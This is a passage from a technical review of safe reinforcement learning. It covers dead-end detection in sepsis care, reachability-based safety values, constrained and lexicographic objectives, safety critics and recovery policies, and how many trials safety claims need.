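| Treatments flagged red 24 hours before the end | More than 12% | 0.6% |
| Red flag lasting more than 8 hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The low rates among survivors still produce many false alarms, because survivors greatly outnumber the other patients. If the percentages in the first row apply to the whole test group, the method identified about eight patients who died and five who survived. The five were certainly not in dead ends, since they survived. Patient records cannot confirm that the other eight were, because a treatment that nobody tried might have saved them.

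Fatemi and colleagues' definition of death makes their results harder to interpret. For each patient who died, they treated the last recorded point as the time of death, though it could come hours or days before biological death. Some of these records ended when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment, and death may still have been avoidable when that decision was made.

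They also examined 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag. The 74 who died and the 77 who survived had similar estimated values and severity scores beforehand. Both groups' values fell sharply 4 to 8 hours before the flag, while clinicians were greatly increasing fluids and vasopressors. After the flag, the survivors improved and the others got worse. The treatments they received also had lower estimated values than the fifth-best of the 25 options.

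The researchers suggest that better treatments were available and that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the dead ends. But clinicians may have increased treatment because the patients were already getting worse, which would again be confounding by indication. The finding that other treatments were better also relies on the network's own estimates. The researchers did not test the network at another hospital or have clinicians review the treatments it suggested.

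### Estimating the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to raise warnings earlier. Their networks estimate the whole distribution of possible outcomes instead of the average. The method then uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes (the worst 10% when α is 0.1).

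In this problem there are only two outcomes, −1 for death and 0 for recovery. If the probability of death is p, the worst-case value is therefore:

CVaR = −min(1, p/α)

With α at 0.1, a 5% risk of death gives a worst-case value of −0.5, and any risk of 10% or more gives −1. If the estimates are exact, this value is just the probability of death on a different scale, so lowering the original method's alarm threshold would have the same effect.

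LifeGate is a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without entering a zone that pushes it towards death. Over 10,000 runs with two bad policies, the new method raised the alarm an average of three steps earlier than the original method. However, the new method's threshold of −0.5 corresponds to a 5% risk of death, while the original's threshold of −0.15 corresponds to 15%. A lower risk threshold would give earlier alarms even without a better estimate of the risk.

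The sepsis test used 6,188 patients from the MIMIC-IV database, of whom 836 died. The new method raised warnings about 10 hours earlier on average. It also raised them earlier for survivors by a similar amount, so earlier warning alone does not show that it identified dying patients better.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) gives stronger evidence because it does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher danger score than a randomly chosen survivor. Killian and colleagues also added a penalty that lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the records. The table shows the AUC with and without each change.

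| | Average outcome only | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| With the penalty | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Either change alone brought more than 80% of the total improvement. Exact worst-case values would rank patients no better than exact averages, so the gain probably comes from more accurate learning. AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.79, a relative increase of about 20%. The paper describes this as a 20% increase in detection, but AUC doesn't measure the number of dying patients identified.

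### Keeping the worst safety margin

All these estimates treat failure as an event that either happens or doesn't. In many physical tasks, a designer can also measure how far the agent is from failure. For the car, this margin is the distance to the wall. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, uses such a margin to find the states from which a system can still stay safe. Its value function is the smallest margin along the whole future path, assuming that the agent acts to make this minimum as large as possible:

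V(s) = max over policies of min over time of m(sₜ)

Here m(s) is the margin, which is positive in safe states and negative in failure states. For a car at distance x and speed v, the best policy is to brake fully, and the value is x − v²/16. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 metres to stop, so the value is 5 metres when the car is 30 metres away and −1 metre when it is 24 metres away. The boundary is where the value is zero.

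Adding up the margins along a path can rank a path that fails above one that stays safe. Suppose one path has margins of 5, 5, 5 and −1, and another has a margin of 1 at all four steps. The first path has the larger sum, 14 against 4, but it ends in failure. Comparing the minimum margins, −1 and 1, correctly ranks the second path higher.

A limit on the sum of costs, as in a CMDP, permits some failures whenever the budget is above zero, and more if costs are discounted. If costs cannot be negative, a budget of exactly zero rules out failure, but no policy can meet it in a task where some risk is unavoidable.

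The classical way to calculate reachability values is to divide the state space into a grid, and it requires a model of how the system moves. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, adapted the calculation so that an agent can learn the values from experience. Their discounted equation is:

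V(s) = (1 − γ)m(s) + γ min{m(s), max V(s′)}

The inner maximum is over the available actions. Without discounting, the equation can have many solutions, as can the equation for the survival Q-function when waiting has no hazard. For example, if the agent can stay in a place with a margin of 5, V = min{5, V} holds for any V up to 5. With a discount factor below 1, the only solution is 5.

Discounting also makes dangerous states look safer, because it gives weight to the margins before the failure. Suppose the margin stays at 10 for ten steps and then falls to −1, whatever the agent does. The true value is −1. With γ at 0.9 the discounted value is 6.2, and even at 0.99 it is slightly above zero. At 0.999 it is −0.89, which correctly identifies the state as unsafe. The discounted value approaches the true one as γ approaches 1.

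### Estimating the probability of a violation

Margins are also harder to interpret when outcomes are random, because a positive average margin does not mean that the agent is safe. If the worst margin on a path is 1 metre with a probability of 99% and −50 metres with a probability of 1%, the average is about 0.5 metres.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this by estimating the probability of a violation. Their method, RESPO, assigns each state a cost, which is zero if the state is safe and positive if it is not. The probability φ that a policy ever enters an unsafe state then satisfies:

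φ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and E[φ(s′)] otherwise

In a deterministic task, φ is either 0 or 1. If the safest policy has a φ of 0, the agent maximises reward while keeping its future cost at zero. If a violation is unavoidable, it ignores reward and minimises the total discounted cost. When violations are partly random, the objective combines the two goals:

maximise E[(1 − φ*)V − φ*V_c]

Here V is the expected reward, V_c is the expected cost, and φ* is the probability of a violation under the policy with the lowest expected cost. The formula also has a constraint, V_c = 0, that applies with probability 1 − φ*.

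Minimising cost matters because an agent can still limit the damage after failure becomes unavoidable. From 24 metres, the car hits the wall at 4 m/s if it brakes fully and at 20 m/s if it doesn't brake. Both actions have a Q_D of −1, so the dead-end value does not favour braking, but a cost that increases with impact speed does. In tasks where a violation does not end the episode, the agent may also be able to return to safety. Ganai and colleagues prove that in deterministic tasks with a discount factor close enough to 1, their best policy returns to safety whenever this is possible.

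An earlier method, RCRL, minimises only the worst violation once safety is impossible. It therefore scores a path with violations of 5, 3, 3 and 3 the same as one with a single violation of 5. Summing the costs ranks the second path as better and lets the agent learn from improvements that leave the worst violation unchanged.

However, the policy with the lowest expected cost is not always the least likely to commit a violation. Suppose one policy always commits a violation with a cost of 1, and another has a 5% chance of committing a violation with a cost of 100. The first has the lower expected cost, so φ* is 1 and reward has no effect on the objective, even though the agent could avoid any violation 95% of the time by following the second policy.

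Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on three sets of simulated control tasks. They report high rewards with few or no violations compared with other constrained methods. They also prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, which does not rule out a much safer one.

### Reaching a goal and staying safe afterwards

Many tasks require an agent to reach a goal and avoid hazards. The standard "reach-avoid" value accounts for safety only until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent can arrive in a state from which a later crash is unavoidable.

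Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, correct this by changing what counts as reaching the goal. Let g(s) be a score that is positive only at the goal, and let V_A(s) be the best worst-case margin the agent can achieve from state s onwards. They replace the goal score with:

min{g(s), V_A(s)}

The new score is positive only if the agent is at the goal and can still avoid every hazard afterwards. Suppose the car's goal is a marker 10 metres before the wall. At 20 m/s, V_A at the marker is 10 − 25 = −15, so passing the marker does not count as reaching the goal. At 12 m/s, V_A is 10 − 9 = 1, so passing it counts.

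The best action can also depend on what has already happened. An agent that has reached its goal can stay away from hazards, but an agent in the same position that has not reached it may need to pass close to them. The method therefore adds the best goal score and the worst margin so far to the agent's state.

In an expanded version of the paper, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) compared their algorithm, DOHJ-PPO, with ten others, including RESPO. The tasks used two simulated running robots, an F-16 aircraft and a robot among hazards. DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate on every task, measured over 1,000 test runs per task. Most of the other algorithms often reached the goal or often stayed safe, but few regularly did both.

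The theory assumes deterministic transitions. When the researchers added random disturbances to HalfCheetah, their algorithm's peak success rate on the goal-and-safety task was 8% to 22% above the next best at moderate noise levels. At the highest noise level, all the algorithms did equally badly. These figures come from the best learning curve of three random seeds, so they do not show how reliably each algorithm performs.

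### How errors move the boundary

Each method needs different information to find the boundary.

| Method | What the designer provides | What the agent must experience or find in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Dead-end limits | A list of failure states | Failures after each of the actions available in a dead end |
| Medical dead ends, including the worst-case version | The outcome of each stay and the alarm thresholds | Enough deaths, and different treatments of similar patients |
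| Reachability value | A safety margin for every state | States on both sides of the boundary |
| RESPO | A cost that is zero only in safe states | Paths with and without violations |
| DOHJ-PPO | A safety margin and a goal score | What happens after the agent reaches the goal |

Errors in these estimates can make the boundary appear too late. Taking the highest of several uncertain values of Q_D favours overestimates, a bias similar to the one Gao and colleagues found in cost estimates. If this adds 0.05 at each step back from the failure, a dead end ten steps earlier gets a value of −0.5 instead of −1. Fatemi and colleagues note that such overestimation reduces false alarms but makes the method miss more dead ends. Their training data has an opposite bias because they added extra copies of the last steps before death to each batch, which can make death look more likely than it was.

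An estimate can also place the boundary too early if it measures danger under the wrong policy. A car 30 metres from a wall will crash if it never brakes, but the state is not a dead end, because a better driver could stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) describes this problem in a method whose safety critic learns to estimate eventual failure under the agent's current task policy. Early in training this policy is poor, so the agent avoids safe states it has not yet learned to handle. The paper's method instead estimates the danger under the safest policy, which gives the agent more room to explore.

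That paper's safety critic discounts future failures, so the alarm threshold depends on how long a dead end can take to lead to failure. If a dead end leads to failure within H steps, its score is at least γᴴ⁻¹, while a state from which the agent can certainly stay safe has a score of 0. With γ at 0.9, this minimum is 0.39 when H is 10 and 0.006 when H is 50. When H is 50, an estimation error of 0.01 can therefore make a dead end look safe.

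The boundary can also move when road conditions change. On a wet road where the car can slow by only 5 m/s every second, it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A value function trained on dry roads would place the boundary 15 metres too close to the wall. A designer who uses a margin can allow for such errors in metres, for example by requiring a value of at least 15 instead of 0. A similar buffer is harder to add to Q_D, which in this example jumps from 0 to −1 at the boundary and doesn't show how close a safe state is to it.

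## Rules that rank survival above reward

Even when an agent can estimate how likely an action is to end in failure, the designer has to decide how much reward the agent should give up to lower that risk. The designer can constrain the risk, rank survival strictly above reward, or use a switching rule, which leaves the task policy unchanged but blocks or replaces its actions when the estimated risk gets too high.

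### Limiting the probability of failure

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011, first published in 2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, defined risk as the probability of ever entering a failure state. They gave the example of a chemical plant, where the return is the plant's yield. It seemed wrong to them to count the cost of an explosion in the same number, especially when human lives are at stake. Their agent instead maximises the return while keeping the risk below a limit ω. It does this by maximising a weighted difference:

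V_ξ = ξV − ρ

Here V is the expected return, ρ is the risk and ξ is a weight. The algorithm searches for the right weight:

1. It sets ξ to 0, so the agent ignores reward and learns the lowest-risk policy it can. If even this policy exceeds ω, the algorithm has found no solution.
2. It raises ξ slightly, and the agent continues learning from its existing estimates.
3. It repeats step 2 until the risk exceeds ω, and keeps the best policy that stayed within the limit.

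If return and risk have the same discount factor, giving return a weight of ξ has the same effect as setting a failure penalty of 1/ξ. The algorithm therefore in effect starts with an infinite penalty and lowers it until the agent's risk is too high.

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried this on a grid of 36 cells, 11 of them failure states along two edges. One goal was next to these cells and another was further away. The agent slipped in a wrong direction 21% of the time, and the risk limit was 13%. The lowest-risk policy met the limit when starting from any of the other 25 cells and had an average value of 0.442. The highest-value policy scored 0.46 but exceeded the limit when starting from two of the cells. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between the two that still met the limit everywhere.

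The main test was a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller had to keep the outflow near a target for 16 steps without letting the tank get too full or too empty, while the inflow varied at random. The table gives the total squared deviation from the target, so lower is better.

| Controller | 20% risk allowed | 10% risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier analytical method | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
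| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned, fixed sequence of actions | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The analytical method also produces a fixed sequence, so the last row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the learned controller did better than the analytical method with the looser limit and worse with the tighter one. When Geibel and Wysotzki added limits on the concentrations of two chemicals, the lowest risk their algorithm reached was 6.2%, so it could not have met a limit of 5%.

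### What an average budget permits

Suppose a delivery robot drives 100 routes equally often and the designer allows a 1% risk of failure. A policy that is safe on 99 routes and crashes every time on the other meets this limit exactly. If reckless driving earns the most reward on that route, a reward-maximising agent has a reason to take all of the allowed risk there.

Geibel and Wysotzki's limit can rule this out because it can apply to each starting state separately. The risk from the start of the last route is 100%, so the policy breaks the limit. But the limit still averages over everything that happens after the start. A 1% limit on every route allows the robot to take a fatal shortcut every time it reaches a particular crossing, if it reaches that crossing on only 1% of its trips.

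A limit on the average number of unsafe steps is stricter than the same limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state, if the count is undiscounted. Wachi and colleagues point out that the average is never lower than the probability, so limiting the average also limits the probability. This can be much too strict if episodes continue after a violation. An agent with a 1% chance of spending 50 steps in an unsafe area averages 0.5 unsafe steps, 50 times its probability of entering the area.

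### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

Geibel and Wysotzki's agent has to settle on a policy before each change of weight. The Lagrange multiplier method adjusts the weight while the policy is still changing. In the version that Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used as a comparison for their own method, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It acts, and updates its estimates of return and risk.
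2. It changes its policy to increase the return minus λ times the risk.
3. It changes λ in proportion to the estimated risk minus the allowed risk ε, but never lets λ fall below 0.

Suppose one action earns 10 with a 30% risk and another earns 8 with a 2% risk. The risk limit is 5%, λ starts at 0, and each update adds ten times the excess risk. While the agent takes the risky action, λ rises to 2.5, 5 and then 7.5. The safer action is better once λ exceeds 7.14, so the agent switches to it. Because the safer action's risk is below the limit, λ then falls by 0.3 per update, and after two updates the agent returns to the risky action.

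In the long run, this agent takes the risky action in about 11% of updates, which gives an average risk of 5%. The average meets the limit, but a designer who stops training at the wrong moment gets a policy with a 30% risk. A policy that changes more gradually may settle on a random mixture of the two actions that has the same average risk.

Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the starting value of λ also strongly affected the results, and the best values for their tasks ranged from 10 to 5,000. Each constraint normally needs its own multiplier, although the survival constraint of Milosevic and colleagues combines any number of limits under a single multiplier.

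### Requiring the agent to reach its goal

An agent can often meet a limit on failure by doing nothing. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a minimum probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state. In one example, a warehouse vehicle must have a probability of at least p of reaching a loading dock without hitting workers, while using as little battery power as possible.

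The starting point is a function v that is 1 at the goal, 0 in unsafe states and γE[v(s′)] everywhere else. Discounting can only lower v, so v never exceeds the true probability of success. If v is at least p, the policy provably succeeds with probability at least p. But v can be far below the true probability. For a vehicle that succeeds in 90% of its trips, with each trip taking 100 steps, v is only 0.33 when γ is 0.99.

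To correct this, Pan and colleagues divide the estimate by the average discount over successful trips. That average is 0.37 here, which brings the estimate back to 0.9. The agent has to learn this average, so the corrected number is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. The practical algorithm also doesn't enforce the requirement at every update. It focuses on raising the probability of success in states where the estimate is below p, and in other states it also reduces cost.

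The agent also receives a signal in states far from the goal, because it learned too little from a reward given only at the goal. With this signal, a simulated one-legged robot reached its goal in 94% of attempts, compared with 32% without it. When p was 0, the same robot barely moved. With any value from 0.1 to 0.7, it usually reached the goal at a moderate extra cost. Above 0.7, the cost rose steeply for little gain. In this test, p unexpectedly worked more like a weight on success than like the probability it is supposed to represent.

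### Strict ranking and its tolerance

A designer who doesn't know what level of safety is achievable can rank survival above reward instead of setting a limit. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published an algorithm for such rankings in 1998, and Skalse and colleagues extended it to neural networks and added a tolerance, τ. Their agent learns one Q-function for survival and another for reward, and chooses an action as follows:

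1. It finds the highest survival value among the available actions.
2. It discards every action whose survival value is more than τ below the highest.
3. It takes the remaining action with the highest reward value, apart from occasional random actions to explore.

When the agent updates its reward values, it considers only the next actions that would pass the survival test. Otherwise the values would include rewards the agent cannot collect, because the actions leading to them fail the test.

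Consider three actions:

| Action | Survival probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9999 | 1 |
| B | 0.9998 | 100 |
| C | 0.95 | 1,000 |

When τ is 0, as in the 1998 rule, the agent takes A, and would do so even if B's reward were a million. The two actions' survival rates differ by one death in 10,000 attempts, and the agent would have to try each action about 120,000 times to measure that difference reliably. If its survival estimates are off by 0.01, the choice between A and B is close to random, and reward still has no influence. Learned estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the agent would hardly ever compare rewards.

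With τ at 0.001, the agent treats A and B as equally safe and takes B. It still rejects C, however large C's reward. However, this tolerance lets the agent give up a little safety at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once learning has converged, the total loss in the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when τ is 0.001 and γ is 0.99. Without discounting, there is no such limit. An agent that accepts an avoidable 0.001 risk of death at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

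A tolerance also makes the ranking depend on which other actions are available. Suppose three actions have survival probabilities of 0.9990, 0.9985 and 0.9980, the riskier actions give more reward, and the tolerance τ is 0.0007. The agent takes the second action, because the third is more than τ below the first. If the first action becomes unavailable, the third is within τ of the best remaining action, so the agent switches to it and takes a bigger risk, even though it never chose the action that was removed.

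Skalse and colleagues also built versions that adjust the policy directly. These maximise the first objective, record the level reached, and then maximise reward with a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the first objective within τ of that level, so the limit depends on the agent's own performance.

They ran each algorithm ten times on three simulated tasks:

- In a pole-balancing task where the cart had to stay inside a safe region, all versions became quite safe. The Q-learning version earned about as much as agents with no safety objective.
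- In a grid with unsafe squares, the Q-learning version was the safest of all the methods but earned nothing. The policy-based versions were about as safe as a standard multiplier method and earned more.
- At a busy road junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but still learned to collect more reward.

Skalse and colleagues call the junction result a graceful failure because the agent falls back on its second objective when the first is too hard. For a car this is a poor outcome, since a designer who ranks survival first would rather it stop than drive efficiently through a junction while crashing as often as an agent acting at random.

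### Safety critics

Constraints and rankings shape the policy that the agent learns. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, also check each action just before the agent takes it. Their safety critic estimates the discounted probability of eventual failure:

Q_safe(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ_safe E[Q_safe(s′,a′)]

The indicator I(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. The critic learns from the estimate for the next state, so nobody has to label the steps before a crash by hand.

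The agent first practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. It discards actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε and favours those just below it, which teaches the critic where the boundary lies. The agent then moves to the real task. At each step it samples several actions from its policy, discards the unsafe ones and picks from the rest. If all are unsafe, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. A Lagrange multiplier also steers the policy away from actions that the critic rates as unsafe.

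Discounting lowers the score of delayed failures, so the threshold does not limit the probability of failing during an episode. With the default values of 0.1 for ε and 0.7 for γ_safe, an action that leads to certain failure in seven steps scores only 0.08 and passes. A constant 4% risk of failure per step also passes, with a score of 0.085, although the agent then has less than a 2% chance of surviving 100 steps.

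Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted risk stays below ε throughout training on the new task, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, the practice data must cover every state and action the agent meets later, and a safe action must always exist. Every step that can lead to failure must do so with a probability above ε, which excludes the 4% case.

All tests of the method were in simulation. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 m/s fell in about 5% of episodes while learning to walk at 0.4 m/s. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. A robot hand learning to turn a cube dropped it least often with this method, but became better at turning it without the critic. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent walked around the pits when ε was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2.

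### Recovery RL

Discarding actions helps only if the task policy also proposes safe ones. Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, trains a second policy whose only aim is to lower the critic's estimate. This gives it a learned way out of danger, unlike the opposite-action override of Ye and colleagues. The loop is:

1. Before the task begins, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded examples of violations.
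2. At each step, the task policy proposes an action.
3. If the estimated risk is at most ε, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses another.
4. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the action that the agent took. The task policy learns as if the agent had taken the proposed action.

The relabelling in step 4 lets the task policy learn the consequences of its own proposals. If it proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy turns the robot round, the task policy learns that this proposal leads away from the goal. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

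The main measure was successes divided by violations, with 1 added to each. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next-best method in six simulated tasks. It did 3 times better on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. The measure doesn't put survival first, because an agent with 1,000 successes and 20 violations scores almost the same as one with 47 successes and no violations.

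The method also needs recorded failures before the task begins. For the surgical robot, the researchers recorded 6,000 steps by steering the instrument towards the nearest obstacle, and 649 of these steps were violations. But people can supervise these failures.

Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. In a task where a gripper had to pull out one block without toppling others, the recovery policy was in control during at least 95% of violations. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't avert the violation. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy wasn't in control during any of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger every time.

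### Better decisions about when to switch

Later researchers worked on both kinds of error. In *SAC-Loco* (2025), a four-legged robot has a compliant walking policy and a separate safe policy for emergencies. After training the safe policy, the researchers start it from dangerous states and record whether it saves the robot. A critic learns from these trials to predict whether a rescue would still work, and the safe policy takes over when the prediction falls below a threshold.

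Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, address dangers that the critic misses because it has seen too little data. Their critic outputs a risk estimate and three further numbers, ν, α and β, from which the algorithm calculates the uncertainty of that estimate:

σ² = β / (ν(α − 1))

The number ν measures how much evidence supports the estimate, so with α and β fixed, ten times as much evidence cuts the uncertainty to a tenth. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. It learns beforehand from people steering the robot out of near-failures, since practising recovery on a real robot could damage it.

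Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm plugging in a USB connector. SEVI had 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based methods. It can still allow a dangerous action if its critic is confident but wrong. The recovery policy may also fail in states unlike anything in the data, because it learned from a limited set of demonstrations.

*SafeExplorer* addresses a problem that switching to a recovery controller causes in PPO. PPO improves a policy using the results of that policy's own actions, so it learns incorrectly when the controller chose some of them. Relabelling these actions works for the Q-learning in Recovery RL but biases PPO. SafeExplorer instead counts the rewards earned during a recovery but leaves the recovery actions out of the policy update.

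SafeExplorer switches to a recovery controller when the robot leaves a region around its normal posture. The designer sets this region and widens it during training. Over ten seeds per robot, SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer training falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on Ant and 21 times fewer on Go1, with equal or higher final reward. These results depend on already having a working recovery controller. On Ant, 8.7% of recovery attempts ended in a fall. Because the policy learns with the controller's help, the researchers expect the controller to stay active after training.

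### Guarantees and wrong estimates

Few of these methods guarantee safety while the agent is learning. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by interacting with their environment under a limit on expected total cost. One has a proven safety guarantee during training, and five have one only after training converges. The other twelve, including the most widely used multiplier methods, have neither.

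| Rule | Guarantee during training | Guarantee after training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted risk (Geibel and Wysotzki) | None | None in advance, but the designer can measure the final risk |
| Lagrange multiplier | None for most algorithms | Proven for some algorithms |
| Strict ranking (Skalse and colleagues) | None | Lowest achievable risk in small tasks, if τ is small enough |
| Safety critic (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Discounted risk below ε, if the critic is exact and the other assumptions hold | The same, while the critic stays active |
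| Recovery RL and SEVI | None | None |

The guarantee for strict ranking also requires the agent to try every action, including fatal ones, in every state infinitely often. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot.

The methods respond differently when the danger estimate is wrong. Suppose an action has a true risk of 20% but an estimated risk of 2%, and the limit is 5%. Under a constraint, λ falls and the policy shifts towards the dangerous action as training continues. A strict ranking selects the action whenever the alternatives look riskier, even if they yield more reward. A switching rule allows the action each time the task policy proposes it, until enough failures have corrected the critic.

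A strict ranking is unaffected if every estimated probability is too high by the same amount, because it only compares actions with each other. Under a constraint, the same error can keep raising the multiplier λ until reward hardly matters. With a switching rule, the recovery policy may stay in control all the time, so the agent never tries the actions that would show the estimate is wrong. A margin-based reachability value can replace the learned probability, but errors in it have similar effects.

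Srinivasan and colleagues saw this excessive caution early in training, when their critic rejected most safe actions. They trained the critic mainly on recent episodes, which avoids the inflated scores that old failures cause in Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer.

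## Measured effects on safety and task performance

A safety method can change how often an agent fails during training, how often the finished policy fails and how much reward it collects. A fair comparison includes all three figures, plus the return of only the policies that meet the safety limit. Without this last figure, an agent that ignores the limit can look best.

Failures during training matter most when the agent learns on a real machine. *SHAPO* (2026), a study of safer exploration, tracks cost throughout training and reports a cost rate, the total cost divided by the number of steps. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) evaluate only the finished policy in *SB-TRPO* because they assume training takes place in a simulator or another setting where accidents do no harm.

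Wagner and colleagues report the share of episodes without a violation and a "safe reward", the average return with every unsafe episode counted as zero. This measure doesn't rank safety above return. An agent that earns 10 per episode but commits violations in half of them scores 5, the same as an agent that earns 5 and commits none. If an episode's return is negative, a violation improves the score, because the episode then counts as zero.

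Most benchmarks measure average cost instead of counting failures. A common limit is 25 per episode. In a task where each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, an agent can take 25 unsafe steps in every episode and still count as safe.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

If a policy's true failure rate is p, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. Under this "rule of three", n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one failure occurs.

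Most tests are far smaller. Wagner and colleagues average their results over the last 50 episodes of each training run. If none of those episodes failed, that would support only a failure rate below 6%. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast simulator for comparing safe learning methods and tests each policy in 128 episodes, which without a failure would support a rate below 2.3%. Sharpless and colleagues use 1,000 test runs per task, which without a failure would support a rate below 0.3%.

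Larger tests would run quickly in simulation. CRAX reaches about a million steps per second on some tasks, so 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about half a minute. Safety Gymnasium peaks at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second on the same hardware and would need between 25 minutes and three hours. A real robot completing one trial per minute would need about three weeks of continuous operation for the same number of trials.

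The rule of three also assumes independent trials of one fixed policy, under the conditions it will later face. Trials of several policies cannot simply be pooled, because one training run in ten might produce a dangerous policy. To see how many runs a comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times. On average, the 95% confidence interval for the final score was ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three runs happened to have such similar scores that their interval was narrower than the one from all 20. Many results in earlier sections come from three to five runs.

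### Agents with and without a cost limit

Tomilin and colleagues compared plain PPO, which ignores cost, with seven methods that take it into account. They trained ten agents per method for each combination of eight tasks and three difficulty levels. A method counted as safe on a task if its average cost was below 25.

| Method | How it treats cost | Safe (of 24) | Highest reward among safe methods (of 24) |
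|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with smoother adjustment | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the agent exceeds the limit | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Small policy updates with a bound on cost | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |

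PPOLag was safe most often but rarely had the highest reward. The sharp cost limit exaggerates some differences between methods, though. On the easiest version of Point Goal, where a simple robot drives to goals among hazards, PPOLag counted as safe with a cost of 24.9, while FOCOPS earned more reward but counted as unsafe with a cost of 25.1.

Plain PPO exceeded the limit in 21 combinations. In two of these, the best safe method earned more reward than PPO, and in three it earned at most 7% less. In the other 16 it earned between 8% and 99% less, typically about a third less. This comparison favours the constrained methods because it uses the best of seven, chosen after the results were known.

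| Task and level | Plain PPO (reward / cost) | Constrained method | Reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, 2 | 30.0 / 97.3 | FOCOPS | 73.3 / 24.6 |
| Point Push, 1 | 64.5 / 227.7 | FOCOPS | 64.3 / 24.4 |
| Point Circle, 3 | 127.5 / 99.4 | FOCOPS | 57.7 / 24.0 |
| Humanoid Velocity, 1 | 5,376 / 1,153 | PPOLag | 2,443 / 12.0 |
| Point Push, 1 | 64.5 / 227.7 | PPOSauté | 41.7 / 244.3 |

These final figures do not include violations during training. In Humanoid Velocity, a two-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. P3O finished the easiest level with a cost of 19.3, but over all of training it exceeded the cost limit by an average of more than 25. Of the four methods Tomilin and colleagues examined this way, P3O learned fastest on average and usually violated the cost limit most.

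*SteinGate* (2026) reports similar behaviour on Safety Gymnasium. PPO and TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier stayed above the cost limit for long periods of training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep every policy update within the limit, stayed near or above it.

### When safety and reward rise together

On level 2 of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned more than twice as much reward as unconstrained PPO and incurred a quarter of the safety cost. An unconstrained agent can choose any action a constrained agent can, so the best unconstrained policy scores at least as high as any constrained one. PPO therefore failed to find the best policy here.

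One possible reason is that this level adds solid obstacles, which slow the robot down as well as adding cost, so avoiding them would also help with the task. But PPOSauté also earned twice as much reward as plain PPO on this level, with a cost of 126.9, so the higher reward did not depend on being safe.

Training settings can matter more than the safety method. PPO has a setting that limits how much each update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened it from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O on the easiest Point Push task rose from 25–34 to about 81, while their costs stayed near 25. Unconstrained PPO earned 64.5 with the looser setting. Anyone comparing the tuned constrained agents with this untuned one would have wrongly concluded that the constraint improved performance.

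Some safety terms help an agent learn. Examples are ending the episode when the agent falls in walking tasks and using intrinsic fear in Freeway. In both cases, the safety signal gave useful information that the ordinary reward provided too late or too rarely.

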